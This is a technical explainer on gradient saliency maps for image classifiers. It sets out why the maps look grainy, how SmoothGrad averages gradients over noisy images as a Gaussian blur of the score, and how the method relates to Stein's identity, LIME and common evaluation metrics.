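# How noise in inputs and weights changes gradient saliency maps of image classifiers

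## Gradient saliency maps and why they look noisy

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns one number per class, such as "gazelle" or "spoon". Its answer is the class with the highest number. A gradient saliency map scores each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would affect one of those numbers. Researchers use these maps to check whether a network relies on the object in the picture or on something else, such as the background.

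Gradient saliency maps look grainy, with bright specks scattered over both the object and the background. Some methods produce a cleaner map by computing many maps, each with different random noise added to the image (SmoothGrad), the network's weights (NoiseGrad) or both (FusionGrad), and averaging them. Whether the cleaner map is also a better explanation depends on what the specks are, and researchers still disagree about that.

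### From gradient to picture

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on the image $x$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, the paper that introduced averaging over noisy copies of an image, define the map as the derivative of that score with respect to the image:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the map starts out as 150,528 derivatives, which a single backward pass through the network computes. If each colour value $x_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the score changes by roughly $\sum_i M_i \delta_i$, where $M_i$ is the derivative of the score with respect to $x_i$. The changes must be small enough that the network is approximately linear over the whole change.

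Which score to differentiate is a choice, and it changes the map. The last layer of the network produces a raw number $z_k$ for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Some authors differentiate the logit. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, differentiate the logarithm of the probability. The chain rule connects the options:

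$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c \, \nabla \log p_c$$

Suppose a classifier has two input pixels, $a$ and $b$, and two classes with logits $z_1 = 3a + 2b$ and $z_2 = 3a - 2b$. The logit map for class 1 is (3, 2), so pixel $a$ has the higher saliency. But $a$ raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect which class is predicted. Its saliency is zero in both the log-probability map and the probability map, which are (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.36) when $p_1 = 0.9$.

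The same formula shows why a map of probabilities fades as the network's confidence rises, because every derivative is close to zero near $p_1 = 1$. This is one case of saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The slope at $x = 1$ is only about 0.03, although moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.99. Saturation makes important pixels dark but does not by itself make a map grainy, and the two defects need different remedies.

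Turning the derivatives into a greyscale picture requires several more decisions, including what to do with their signs. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, by taking absolute values. They suggest this helps because a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". On handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative and worth keeping.

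Researchers have no agreed rule for merging the three colour channels. They commonly take either the largest of the three absolute derivatives or their sum, and the two methods can rank pixels differently. For example, a pixel with derivatives (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) scores 0.5 by the maximum and 1.0 by the sum, while one with (0.6, 0, 0) scores 0.6 by both.

A few pixels have much larger derivatives than the rest, and if the largest sets the brightness scale, the map may come out almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives full brightness to about the top 500 pixels in a 224 × 224 map.

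Some methods also multiply the map by the image. The product looks sharper, but part of the sharpness may come from the image itself. Any pixel with the value 0 is also 0 in the product, so if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background gets no saliency even if the classifier relies on it.

These steps also affect how grainy the map looks. Taking absolute values turns a derivative that fluctuates around zero into a positive score, so a pixel whose effect has no consistent direction still appears as a speck.

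### Why the gradient jumps

Most of the classic image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(0, a)$: it passes a positive number on and replaces a negative one by zero. Fix which units are on and which are off, and only multiplication and addition remain. For a plain network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and output weights $w$, the gradient is then

$$\nabla S_c = w^\top D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1$$

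where each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The on-off pattern divides the space of images into regions. Inside a region the network is linear and its gradient constant. At a boundary some entry of some $D_l$ flips, and the gradient generally jumps.

A small change in the input can greatly change the saliency map, even in a network with two input pixels and two units, such as $f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. At (0.61, 0.60), both units are on, the output is 0.25 and the gradient is (5, −3). At (0.60, 0.61), the second unit is off, the output is 0.21 and the gradient is (1, 1). Each pixel changed by 0.01 and the output by only 0.04, but the saliency map went from one bright pixel and one dimmer pixel to two equally bright pixels.

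*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists ResNet101, a 101-layer convolutional network, as piecewise linear in this sense. Several newer networks, including ViT-Base and EfficientNet, use smooth replacements for the ReLU, so their gradients have no jumps but can still change steeply.

Gradients can look noisier in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units per layer and random weights, and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled Brownian motion, with similar values at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, an effect they call shattering.

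The correlation between the gradients for two inputs falls with depth because the inputs share a smaller fraction of their active paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Then a share $(1/2)^L$ of the paths is active for one input and $(1/4)^L$ for both, and the correlation between the two gradients is the ratio, $1/2^L$. After ten layers, this is about one in a thousand. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, slow the decay to $(3/4)^L$, and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity, slows it further to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$.

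These figures don't apply directly to saliency maps, because Balduzzi and colleagues analyse networks before any training and expect shattering to decrease during training. Their quarter-overlap assumption also applies to two typical, different inputs, whereas an image and its nearly identical copy share most of their active units. The same calculation still gives an idea of how depth can lower the correlation between gradients. If 99 per cent of the active units in each layer stay active after a tiny change, and the layers behave independently, the correlation after 50 plain layers is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6.

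For trained networks, this literature started with a single plot by Smilkov and colleagues. They took an image $x$, drew one random perturbation $\epsilon$ with standard deviation 0.01, and recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \epsilon$. The three derivatives swing widely, even though the first and last images look the same to a human and the network classifies every image on the line correctly. To show that the swings matter, the researchers plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest derivative anywhere in the image at that point on the line.

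The plot is striking but provides limited evidence, because it shows only one pixel of one image along one line. The largest derivative, which is the denominator, also changes along that line and may cause some of the swing. Smilkov and colleagues offer the plot as support for a conjecture and ask for further evidence for or against it.

### What the grain could be

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" gives two possible explanations for the grain. The scattered pixels may be central to how the network classifies, in which case the map is a faithful description. The paper favours the second explanation, that the derivative fluctuates at scales too small to matter and the grain is "essentially meaningless local variations".

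Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, defend something close to the former. They measure a map's grain by its "expected frequency", the power-weighted average of its spatial frequencies, which is high for fine speckle and low for broad patches. They then trained networks that differed only in activation function, using either ReLU or softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on all four of their image sets, over ten random seeds each. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ReLU network scored 0.390 in the paper's units and a softplus network with $\beta = 0.9$ scored 0.202.

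That is good evidence that much of the grain comes from the function the network computes, because the grain changes when the function changes, even though the map is always computed with the same plain gradient. It is weaker evidence that the network needs the grainy pixels for its decisions. The theorem linking the grain to those decisions, by which spatially fine gradients reflect sharp changes in the network's output, relies on an idealised model of wide networks and on strong correlation between neighbouring pixels.

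Small, rapid variations in a classifier's function can dominate its gradient even when they barely affect its decision. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour point out that differentiation multiplies every frequency component of a function by its frequency. Consider $f(x) = \sin x + 0.01 \sin 500x$. The ripple is a hundredth the size of the main wave and barely visible in a plot of $f$. The derivative is $\cos x + 5\cos 500x$, in which the ripple is five times the size of the main wave. This derivative is correct, but it describes how $f$ changes over steps much shorter than the ripple. In an 8-bit image, the smallest possible change to a colour value is 1/255 of the range, so a derivative that holds only over shorter steps describes a change that no stored image can undergo.

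A different explanation involves how networks shrink an image as it passes through their layers. Max-pooling replaces each small block of values with its largest. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes how, during backpropagation, the gradient passes only through the most active unit in the block. With a 2 × 2 block and an incoming gradient of 1, that unit receives 1 and its three neighbours receive 0, whereas average-pooling would give each of the four units a quarter.

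Convolutions with stride 2, which move their window two pixels at a time, have a related defect. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 kernel with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is the kernel repeated across the image, with −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three. Taking absolute values would remove this pattern, but a pattern from weights of unequal size would remain visible. The extreme case is a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2, which *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) identifies in both ResNet34 and ResNet50. Three quarters of that layer's inputs receive no gradient through it.

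Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested how much of the grain comes from such operations. In a ResNet50, the high-frequency content of the gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling step, and it did so in much the same way when the network was untrained. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the high-frequency content, as did setting the pooling stride to 1 in VGG16, an older convolutional network. They also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the output responds to a small change in the image. This worked almost as well as using the full gradient, and much better than using a shuffled gradient or zeros. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and propose a filter, FORGrad, to remove them.

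The result from the untrained network is the most informative of these, because the grain in its maps cannot come from patterns learned from data. But calling the grain an "artefact" is slightly misleading. A network with max-pooling responds to the largest value in each block and ignores small changes in the rest, so the checkerboard is a true derivative of the network as built.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Pooling cannot account for what Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found, because their networks shared an architecture and differed only in the activation. Learned reliance on fine detail also fails to explain why an untrained network produces grainy maps. Researchers have not settled how much each cause contributes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) accepts pooling as the likely cause of poor gradient maps in convolutional networks, while *Training Feature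 Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the noise encodes real features or results from a limitation of the method.

### Three kinds of variation

Part of the confusion arises because authors use "noise" for quantities that behave quite differently. We write $g(x; w)$ for the gradient of a network with weights $w$ at image $x$.

Gradient fluctuation is the change in the gradient between nearby images, $g(x + \delta; w) - g(x; w)$ for a small $\delta$. It is a fixed property of the network. Computing the plain gradient map twice for the same image gives the same noisy-looking pattern, apart from rounding differences, because the calculation involves no randomness.

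Sampling error appears only once someone averages over random draws. With $n$ noisy images it is the difference between the average obtained and the one that infinitely many draws would give:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x + \epsilon_i; w) - \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[g(x + \epsilon; w)\right]$$

For independent draws, the typical size of the sampling error in an average of $n$ gradients is the standard deviation of the individual gradients divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so using more computing time to average more draws can make the error arbitrarily small.

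Retraining variation is the difference $g(x; w_1) - g(x; w_2)$ between networks trained alike from different random seeds.

Suppose the derivative at one pixel is 3 in half of the neighbourhood around an image and −1 in the other half. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. Averaging over 25 draws from the neighbourhood gives a standard error of 0.4, and averaging over 100 gives 0.2, but the standard deviation of the derivative itself is still 2. If a second network trained from another seed has a mean of 1.5 at the same pixel, more draws will not remove the difference of 0.5 between the two means. A claim that a method "reduces variance" is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether it refers to the error of the average, the variation of the derivative across the neighbourhood, or the difference between trained networks.

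A single measurement can also combine graininess with variation between retrained networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found visible scatter in expected frequency across ten seeds, which they attribute to the initial weights. This scatter shows that the overall graininess of the maps varies with retraining, but not whether the retrained networks' maps highlight the same pixels.

### Four criteria for judging a map

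A map can look better without being better, so researchers evaluate maps with formulas. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström et al., 2021), which moved the noise from the image to the weights, uses four criteria that recur in later work. Below, $E(x)$ is the map for image $x$, and $E_i$ is its score at pixel $i$.

Localisation asks whether the high scores fall on the object. Relevance rank accuracy takes a mask $GT$ that marks the object, picks as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains, and reports the share that lies inside:

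$$RA = \frac{|E_{topK} \cap GT|}{|GT|}, \qquad K = |GT|$$

The chance level depends on the size of the object. For a 16 × 16 pixel mask in a 32 × 32 pixel image, a random map scores 0.25 on average.

Faithfulness asks whether the scores match the pixels' effect on the output. Faithfulness correlation picks a random set $S$ of pixels, replaces them by a baseline value $\bar{x}$, and records the fall in the class score. Over many such sets it correlates the fall with the summed scores of the replaced pixels:

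$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} E_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}]})\right)$$

Bykov and colleagues use sets of 32 pixels, a black baseline and 100 repetitions. This measure has known weaknesses. Blacking out pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on. Replacing a pixel that is already black has no effect on the output, however steep its gradient. Grainy maps also seem to score higher. When Muzellec and colleagues scored meaningless random maps on a closely related metric, smooth blobs got 0.14 and scattered dots got 0.31, not far below the 0.39 of a real gradient map. Their own filter hardly changed that metric on ResNet50 (0.40 before, 0.39 after). It raised another measure of faithfulness, which tracks the class probability as pixels are inserted and deleted in order of their scores, from 0.18 to 0.28, but they had tuned the filter on that measure,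 though with separate images.

Stability asks how little the map changes when something that should not matter changes. For small changes to the image the usual formula is max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|$$

Lower sensitivity is better. Searching the whole neighbourhood is impossible, so Bykov and colleagues take the largest change over ten random perturbations of radius 0.2, which can underestimate the true maximum but not exceed it. A map that is the same for every image has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. Shrinking all the scores in a map also shrinks its sensitivity, so comparisons between methods need maps on a common scale.

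Sparseness asks how far the map concentrates its scores on few pixels. The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, sorts the $n$ absolute scores from smallest to largest, $e_1 \le \dots \le e_n$, and weights each by its rank $k$:

$$G = \frac{2}{n} \cdot \frac{\sum_k k\, e_k}{\sum_k e_k} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Four equal scores give 0, and the scores (0, 0, 0, 1) give 0.75. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows. The index does not depend on pixel position, so shuffling the pixels of a neat map into random speckle does not change its sparseness.

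None of the four compares a map with the correct one, because no one knows the correct map for a natural photograph, so Smilkov and colleagues relied on visual inspection. An object mask is an unreliable substitute, because a network may have learned to recognise a boat partly by the water, and a map that correctly highlights the water would then score badly. Another option is to ask users, but the results so far are sobering. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, reports that attribution methods, the wider family that includes saliency maps, were enough for people to spot biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

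Bykov and colleagues avoid the problem with the mask by building their own images. They paste handwritten digits onto small, randomly chosen photographs, so that the background carries no information about the class, and mark a square around each digit as the region where the evidence must lie. This makes the localisation score much easier to defend, but it still does not show which pixels inside the square the network relies on.

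## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image

Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if a derivative varies widely between nearly identical images, its average over those images is more informative than its value at any one of them. Computing that average exactly for a 224 × 224 colour image would require integrating over 150,528 dimensions, so SmoothGrad estimates it from random samples.

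### The algorithm

SmoothGrad needs an image $x$, a class $c$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of samples $n$.

1. Draw a noise image $\epsilon_i$, with one independent number from a normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation $\sigma$) for each colour value.
2. Add it to $x$ and compute the gradient of the score for class $c$ at the noisy image.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients, then average them value by value.

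$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + M_c(x + \epsilon_2) + \dots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

The class stays fixed, even if the network would classify some of the noisy copies differently. The method requires no retraining or changes to the network, but it takes $n$ forward and backward passes instead of one. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) give 10 to 50 samples as typical in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. A later paper, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, uses about 50, with noise of 5 to 20 per cent of the pixel range.

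The result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. The formula above averages signed gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead defines SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average, and notes that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed function. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0 but the average absolute value is 3, so fluctuations cancel only in the signed average. The identities that explain SmoothGrad hold only for the signed average, not for versions that average squared gradients or take their variance.

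Adding noise often pushes pixel values outside the valid range. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, added noise of 20 per cent of the range to 1,000 ImageNet images, and 12.6 per cent of the pixel values fell outside it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends keeping every noisy image between 0 and 1. Clipping is one way to do that, but it shifts the average pixel value. For a black pixel coded as 0, clipping returns half of the draws to 0 and raises the mean by about $0.4\sigma$. The gradients are therefore averaged around a slightly greyer pixel, and results that are exact for Gaussian noise become approximate.

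### The limit is the gradient of a blurred score

Write $f$ for the class score and $p_\sigma$ for the density of the noise. The average score over all noisy copies of $x$ is

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[f(x+\epsilon)] = \int f(x+\epsilon)\, p_\sigma(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

The density does not depend on $x$, so differentiating with respect to $x$ affects only $f$:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x+\epsilon)\, p_\sigma(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)]$$

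SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as $n$ grows, so with infinitely many samples, a SmoothGrad map of $f$ is the plain gradient map of another function, $f_\sigma$. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state this as a proposition in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. The integral is a convolution of $f$ with a Gaussian, which in two dimensions is the Gaussian blur used in image-editing software.

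Moving the derivative inside the integral requires that $f$ has no jumps. For example, a step function that is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$ has derivative 0 wherever it exists. SmoothGrad therefore returns 0 everywhere, even though the blurred step slopes upwards. Networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling are continuous and piecewise linear, so the identity holds for them.

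SmoothGrad blurs the score as a function of the whole image. It mixes the score of $x$ with the scores of other images near $x$, but it does not mix a pixel's derivative with those of neighbouring pixels. For example, a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x$ has the gradient $w$ at every image, so SmoothGrad returns $w$ at every noise level, even if $w$ looks like speckle.

SmoothGrad can therefore remove only grain that changes from one nearby image to the next, and the suspected causes of grain differ in this respect. A convolution with stride 2 is a linear operation, so the pattern it imprints on the gradient does not change with the image. The pattern from max-pooling can change, because noise changes which unit in a block is the largest. If four units have equal values and independent noise of equal size, each is the largest in a quarter of the copies and receives a quarter of the averaged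 gradient, as it would with average-pooling.

### Two reductions of variance

The function $f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ is a straight line with a small ripple. Its derivative, $1 + 5\cos(100x)$, swings between −4 and 6. Gaussian blurring multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\omega = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.03$ the factor is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011, which leaves

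$$f_\sigma'(x) \approx 1 + 0.056\cos(100x)$$

This derivative stays between about 0.94 and 1.06, close to the slope of the line.

In practice, people estimate that average from a finite number of noisy copies. The derivatives at the noisy points have a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.5, so an average of 50 has a standard error of $3.5/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.5. That is nine times the ripple left in the exact average and half the slope the method is meant to reveal. Two runs with different random draws would typically differ by 0.7. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 5,000 samples.

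Blurring reduces how much the exact map varies between neighbouring images, here by a factor of 90 for any $n$, while extra samples reduce only the sampling error. A noise level that keeps either the variation or the sampling error small can leave the other large. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the derivatives at the noisy points have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 instead of 3.5, so 50 samples estimate their average precisely. But that average still varies almost as much as the raw derivative.

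In the same example, taking the absolute value before averaging keeps the ripple from cancelling. The mean of $|1 + 5\cos(100x)|$ over a full wave is about 3.2, so the ripple roughly triples the apparent importance of the input.

For a ReLU network the relevant case is a kink. The derivative of $\max(0, x)$ is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. Its average under noise is the probability that the noisy input is positive:

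$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\mathbf{1}\{x + \epsilon > 0\}\right] = \Phi(x/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The step becomes an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.16 at $x = -\sigma$, 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at $x = \sigma$.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a related result for a network with a single ReLU unit. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which closely resembles the normal, the averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of the same unit with softplus in place of the ReLU. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged gradient almost equals the softplus gradient when $\sigma = \sqrt{2\pi}\,\ln 2/\beta$, or about $1.74/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus. At $x = \sigma$, the softplus gradient is 0.85 and the Gaussian average is 0.84. This suggests smoothing with less computation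 by replacing every ReLU with a softplus and computing one gradient, which takes a single pass.

The theorem does not extend to deeper networks, though Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods give visually similar maps there. An exact match would be surprising, because softplus smooths every unit over a fixed range of its input, whereas pixel noise reaches a deep unit only after earlier layers have amplified, damped or mixed it.

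The two-pixel network introduced earlier, $f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, puts these pieces together. Its gradient jumps from (5, −3) at the point (0.61, 0.60) to (1, 1) at (0.60, 0.61). Add noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to both pixels. The inputs to the two units then have noise with standard deviation $0.1\sqrt{2}$, or 0.141. At the first point the first unit is on with probability $\Phi(0.21/0.141) = 0.93$ and the second with probability $\Phi(0.01/0.141) = 0.53$. The exact SmoothGrad map is

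$$(0.93 + 4 \times 0.53,\; 0.93 - 4 \times 0.53) \approx (3.04, -1.18)$$

with the probabilities rounded only for display. At the second point the same calculation gives (2.82, −0.96). The blurring has nearly removed the difference between the two maps, and with 50 samples the sampling error, about 0.28 per pixel, is larger than the difference that remains. The smoothed map at the second point also looks nothing like the gradient there, which was (1, 1). It describes a neighbourhood that straddles the kink.

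### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that SmoothGrad "does not make gradient of score function smooth", which seems to contradict all this. The theorem they base this on is correct under its assumptions, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

They expand the gradient at each noisy image as a Taylor series around $x$ and average over the noise. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so every term with an odd power of some $\epsilon_m$ averages to zero. The even powers have known averages, such as $\sigma^2$ for the square and $3\sigma^4$ for the fourth power. To list the terms that survive, let $k = (k_1, \dots, k_d)$ be a list of non-negative integers, one per pixel value, with the sum $|k|$. $D^{2k} M_c$ is the map differentiated $2k_m$ times with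 respect to each value $x_m$. If the score has $l + 2$ continuous derivatives, with $l$ at least 2, and $n$ is large, the result is Theorem 1, here with the even orders written as $2k_m$:

$$\hat{M}_c \approx M_c + \sum_{p=1}^{\lfloor l/2 \rfloor} \; \sum_{|k| = p} D^{2k} M_c \prod_{m=1}^{d} \left[\frac{1}{(2k_m)!} \cdot \frac{(2k_m)!\;\sigma^{2k_m}}{2^{k_m}\, k_m!}\right] + R$$

In each bracket, the first factor comes from the Taylor series and the second is the average of the $2k_m$-th power of the noise. The remainder $R$ contains derivatives of $M_c$ of order $l + 1$.

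Seo and colleagues look in this formula for a term that corresponds to smoothing, find none, and conclude that SmoothGrad instead adds a series of higher-order derivatives to the ordinary map. But the series is the smoothing. Let $k!$ be the product of the $k_m!$. The factorials $(2k_m)!$ cancel, and the multinomial theorem collects all terms of order $2p$ into

$$\sum_{|k| = p} \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^{p} \frac{D^{2k} M_c}{k!} = \frac{1}{p!}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta\right)^{p} M_c, \qquad \Delta = \sum_{m} \frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_m^2}$$

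The theorem then reads

$$\hat{M}_c \approx M_c + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta M_c + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\Delta^2 M_c + \cdots$$

which is the expansion of $e^{\sigma^2\Delta/2} M_c$, the standard formula for blurring a function with a Gaussian. The same series describes how heat spreads from hot places to cold ones. Its first correction works in just that way. Where a derivative has a local peak, $\Delta M_c$ is negative and the correction lowers it. Where the derivative has a dip, the correction raises it.

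The sine example confirms this. Each application of $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta$ multiplies the ripple $5\cos(100x)$ by −4.5, so the share of the ripple that remains is $1 - 4.5 + 10.1 - 15.2 + \cdots$, which converges to $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$. The partial sums are 1, −3.5, 6.6, −8.6 and 8.5 before they begin to settle. The full series removes 99 per cent of the ripple, but one might miss this because no single term looks like smoothing when the noise is wide compared with the ripple.

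Two statements close to the claim of Seo and colleagues are true. First, SmoothGrad does not alter the network, so the network's own gradient remains as jagged as before. Second, the average over finitely many samples is not smooth in the mathematical sense. If we keep the same 50 noise draws while moving $x$, the single jump in a ReLU's derivative becomes 50 jumps, each one fiftieth as large. Neither statement follows from Theorem 1, which concerns large $n$.

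A separate problem is that ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant inside each linear region, so all higher derivatives are zero there, and they do not exist on the boundaries between regions. If Theorem 1 were applied anyway, every term after the first would vanish and the noise would appear to have no effect. For a single ReLU at $x = \sigma$, the series gives an average gradient of 1, while the true average is 0.84. The remainder accounts for the difference of 0.16, but the theorem bounds the remainder only through derivatives that do not exist at the kink.

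Seo and colleagues address this in a footnote citing results that neural networks can approximate any smooth function. These results do not help, because two functions can be close while their derivatives are far apart. The sine ripple changes $f$ by at most 0.05 but changes its derivative by as much as 5. A more direct repair is to replace each ReLU with a softplus, as *Explaining Explanations* (2020) does for a method that needs second derivatives. All the derivatives then exist, but for a single unit the term of order $2p$ grows in proportion to $(\beta\sigma)^{2p}$. If the softplus is sharp enough to imitate a ReLU, the total cannot be estimated well from the first few terms. The blurring identity avoids these difficulties because it needs only first derivatives.

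Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can compute their series for a real network, because it has too many partial derivatives. To reconcile their theorem with the better-looking maps, they conjecture that higher-order derivatives are somehow related to sensible explanations. At least for SmoothGrad, the theorem and the better-looking maps don't conflict.

### The same map without gradients

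The blurred score can also be differentiated in another way. Substitute $u = x + \epsilon$, so that $x$ appears in the density and not in $f$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(u)\, p_\sigma(u - x)\, du$$

The derivative of the Gaussian density $p_\sigma(u - x)$ with respect to $x$ is $\frac{u-x}{\sigma^2}\,p_\sigma(u-x)$. Hence

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\epsilon\, f(x+\epsilon)\right]$$

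This is Stein's identity. The right-hand side contains only scores, with no gradient of $f$. If the score tends to be higher when the noise brightens pixel $m$, the product $\epsilon_m f(x + \epsilon)$ is positive on average and the pixel gets a positive value. For a ReLU at $x = 0$, the formula gives $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\max(0,\epsilon)]/\sigma^2 = 1/2$, which matches $\Phi(0)$.

In principle, anyone who can query a classifier can therefore compute its SmoothGrad map without access to the weights, but the sampling error is very large for images. Take $f(x) = \sum_m x_m$ with 150,528 inputs. A single gradient gives the correct map, which is 1 for every input. A single draw of Stein's formula gives each input an estimate with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388, because the noise in all the other inputs also changes the score. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would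 take 15 million draws.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use Stein's identity to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by perturbing the input, recording the outputs and fitting a simple model to them. Their variant for continuous inputs, C-LIME, draws points $a$ from a normal distribution around $x$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and fits a linear model $w^\top a + b$ to the scores by least squares. The weights $w$ are the explanation. Setting the derivatives of the expected squared error with respect to $w$ and $b$ to zero gives the usual regression formula, and by Stein's identity the expected SmoothGrad map is the same vector:

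$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$$

The equivalence means that the exact SmoothGrad map contains the slopes of the linear function that best predicts, in the mean-square sense, how the score responds to Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$. Even this function may fit poorly, and the map does not show how well it fits. In the sine example with $\sigma = 0.03$, the fitted line has almost exactly the right slope but accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variance of the score.

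The result does not cover the default version of LIME, which discretises the inputs, weights the samples by their distance from $x$ and limits the number of features. C-LIME omits all three steps. Agarwal and colleagues do treat one kind of regularisation, a squared penalty on the weights with strength $\lambda$, which changes the solution to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$. When every pixel gets the same noise level, the penalty multiplies the whole map by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$ and leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged.

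Agreement in expectation says nothing about how many samples each method needs. For SmoothGrad, suppose the gradient's length never exceeds $B$. Agarwal and colleagues state that the estimated map lies within a distance $\eta$ of the exact one, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{B}{\eta}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ an unspecified constant. Their proof handles each coordinate separately and appears to lose a factor of $d$, but the weak dependence on $d$ is right. The mean squared distance between an average of $n$ independent gradients and its expectation is at most $B^2/n$, however many pixels there are. The catch is that the bound measures error against the largest gradient and not against the average one. In the sine example, where $B = 6$, an error of 0.5 is only 8 per cent of $B$ but half of the slope.

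For C-LIME, with scores between −1 and 1, the corresponding condition is

$$n \ge C\,\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\left(\eta\sigma^2,\; \eta\sigma^3/\|x\|,\; \|x\|,\; 1/\sigma^2\right)^2}$$

The extra factor $d$ is decisive for images. Even without a formal bound, a regression with 150,528 weights and an intercept needs at least 150,529 scores for a unique solution, while each backward pass gives the derivatives for all inputs at once.

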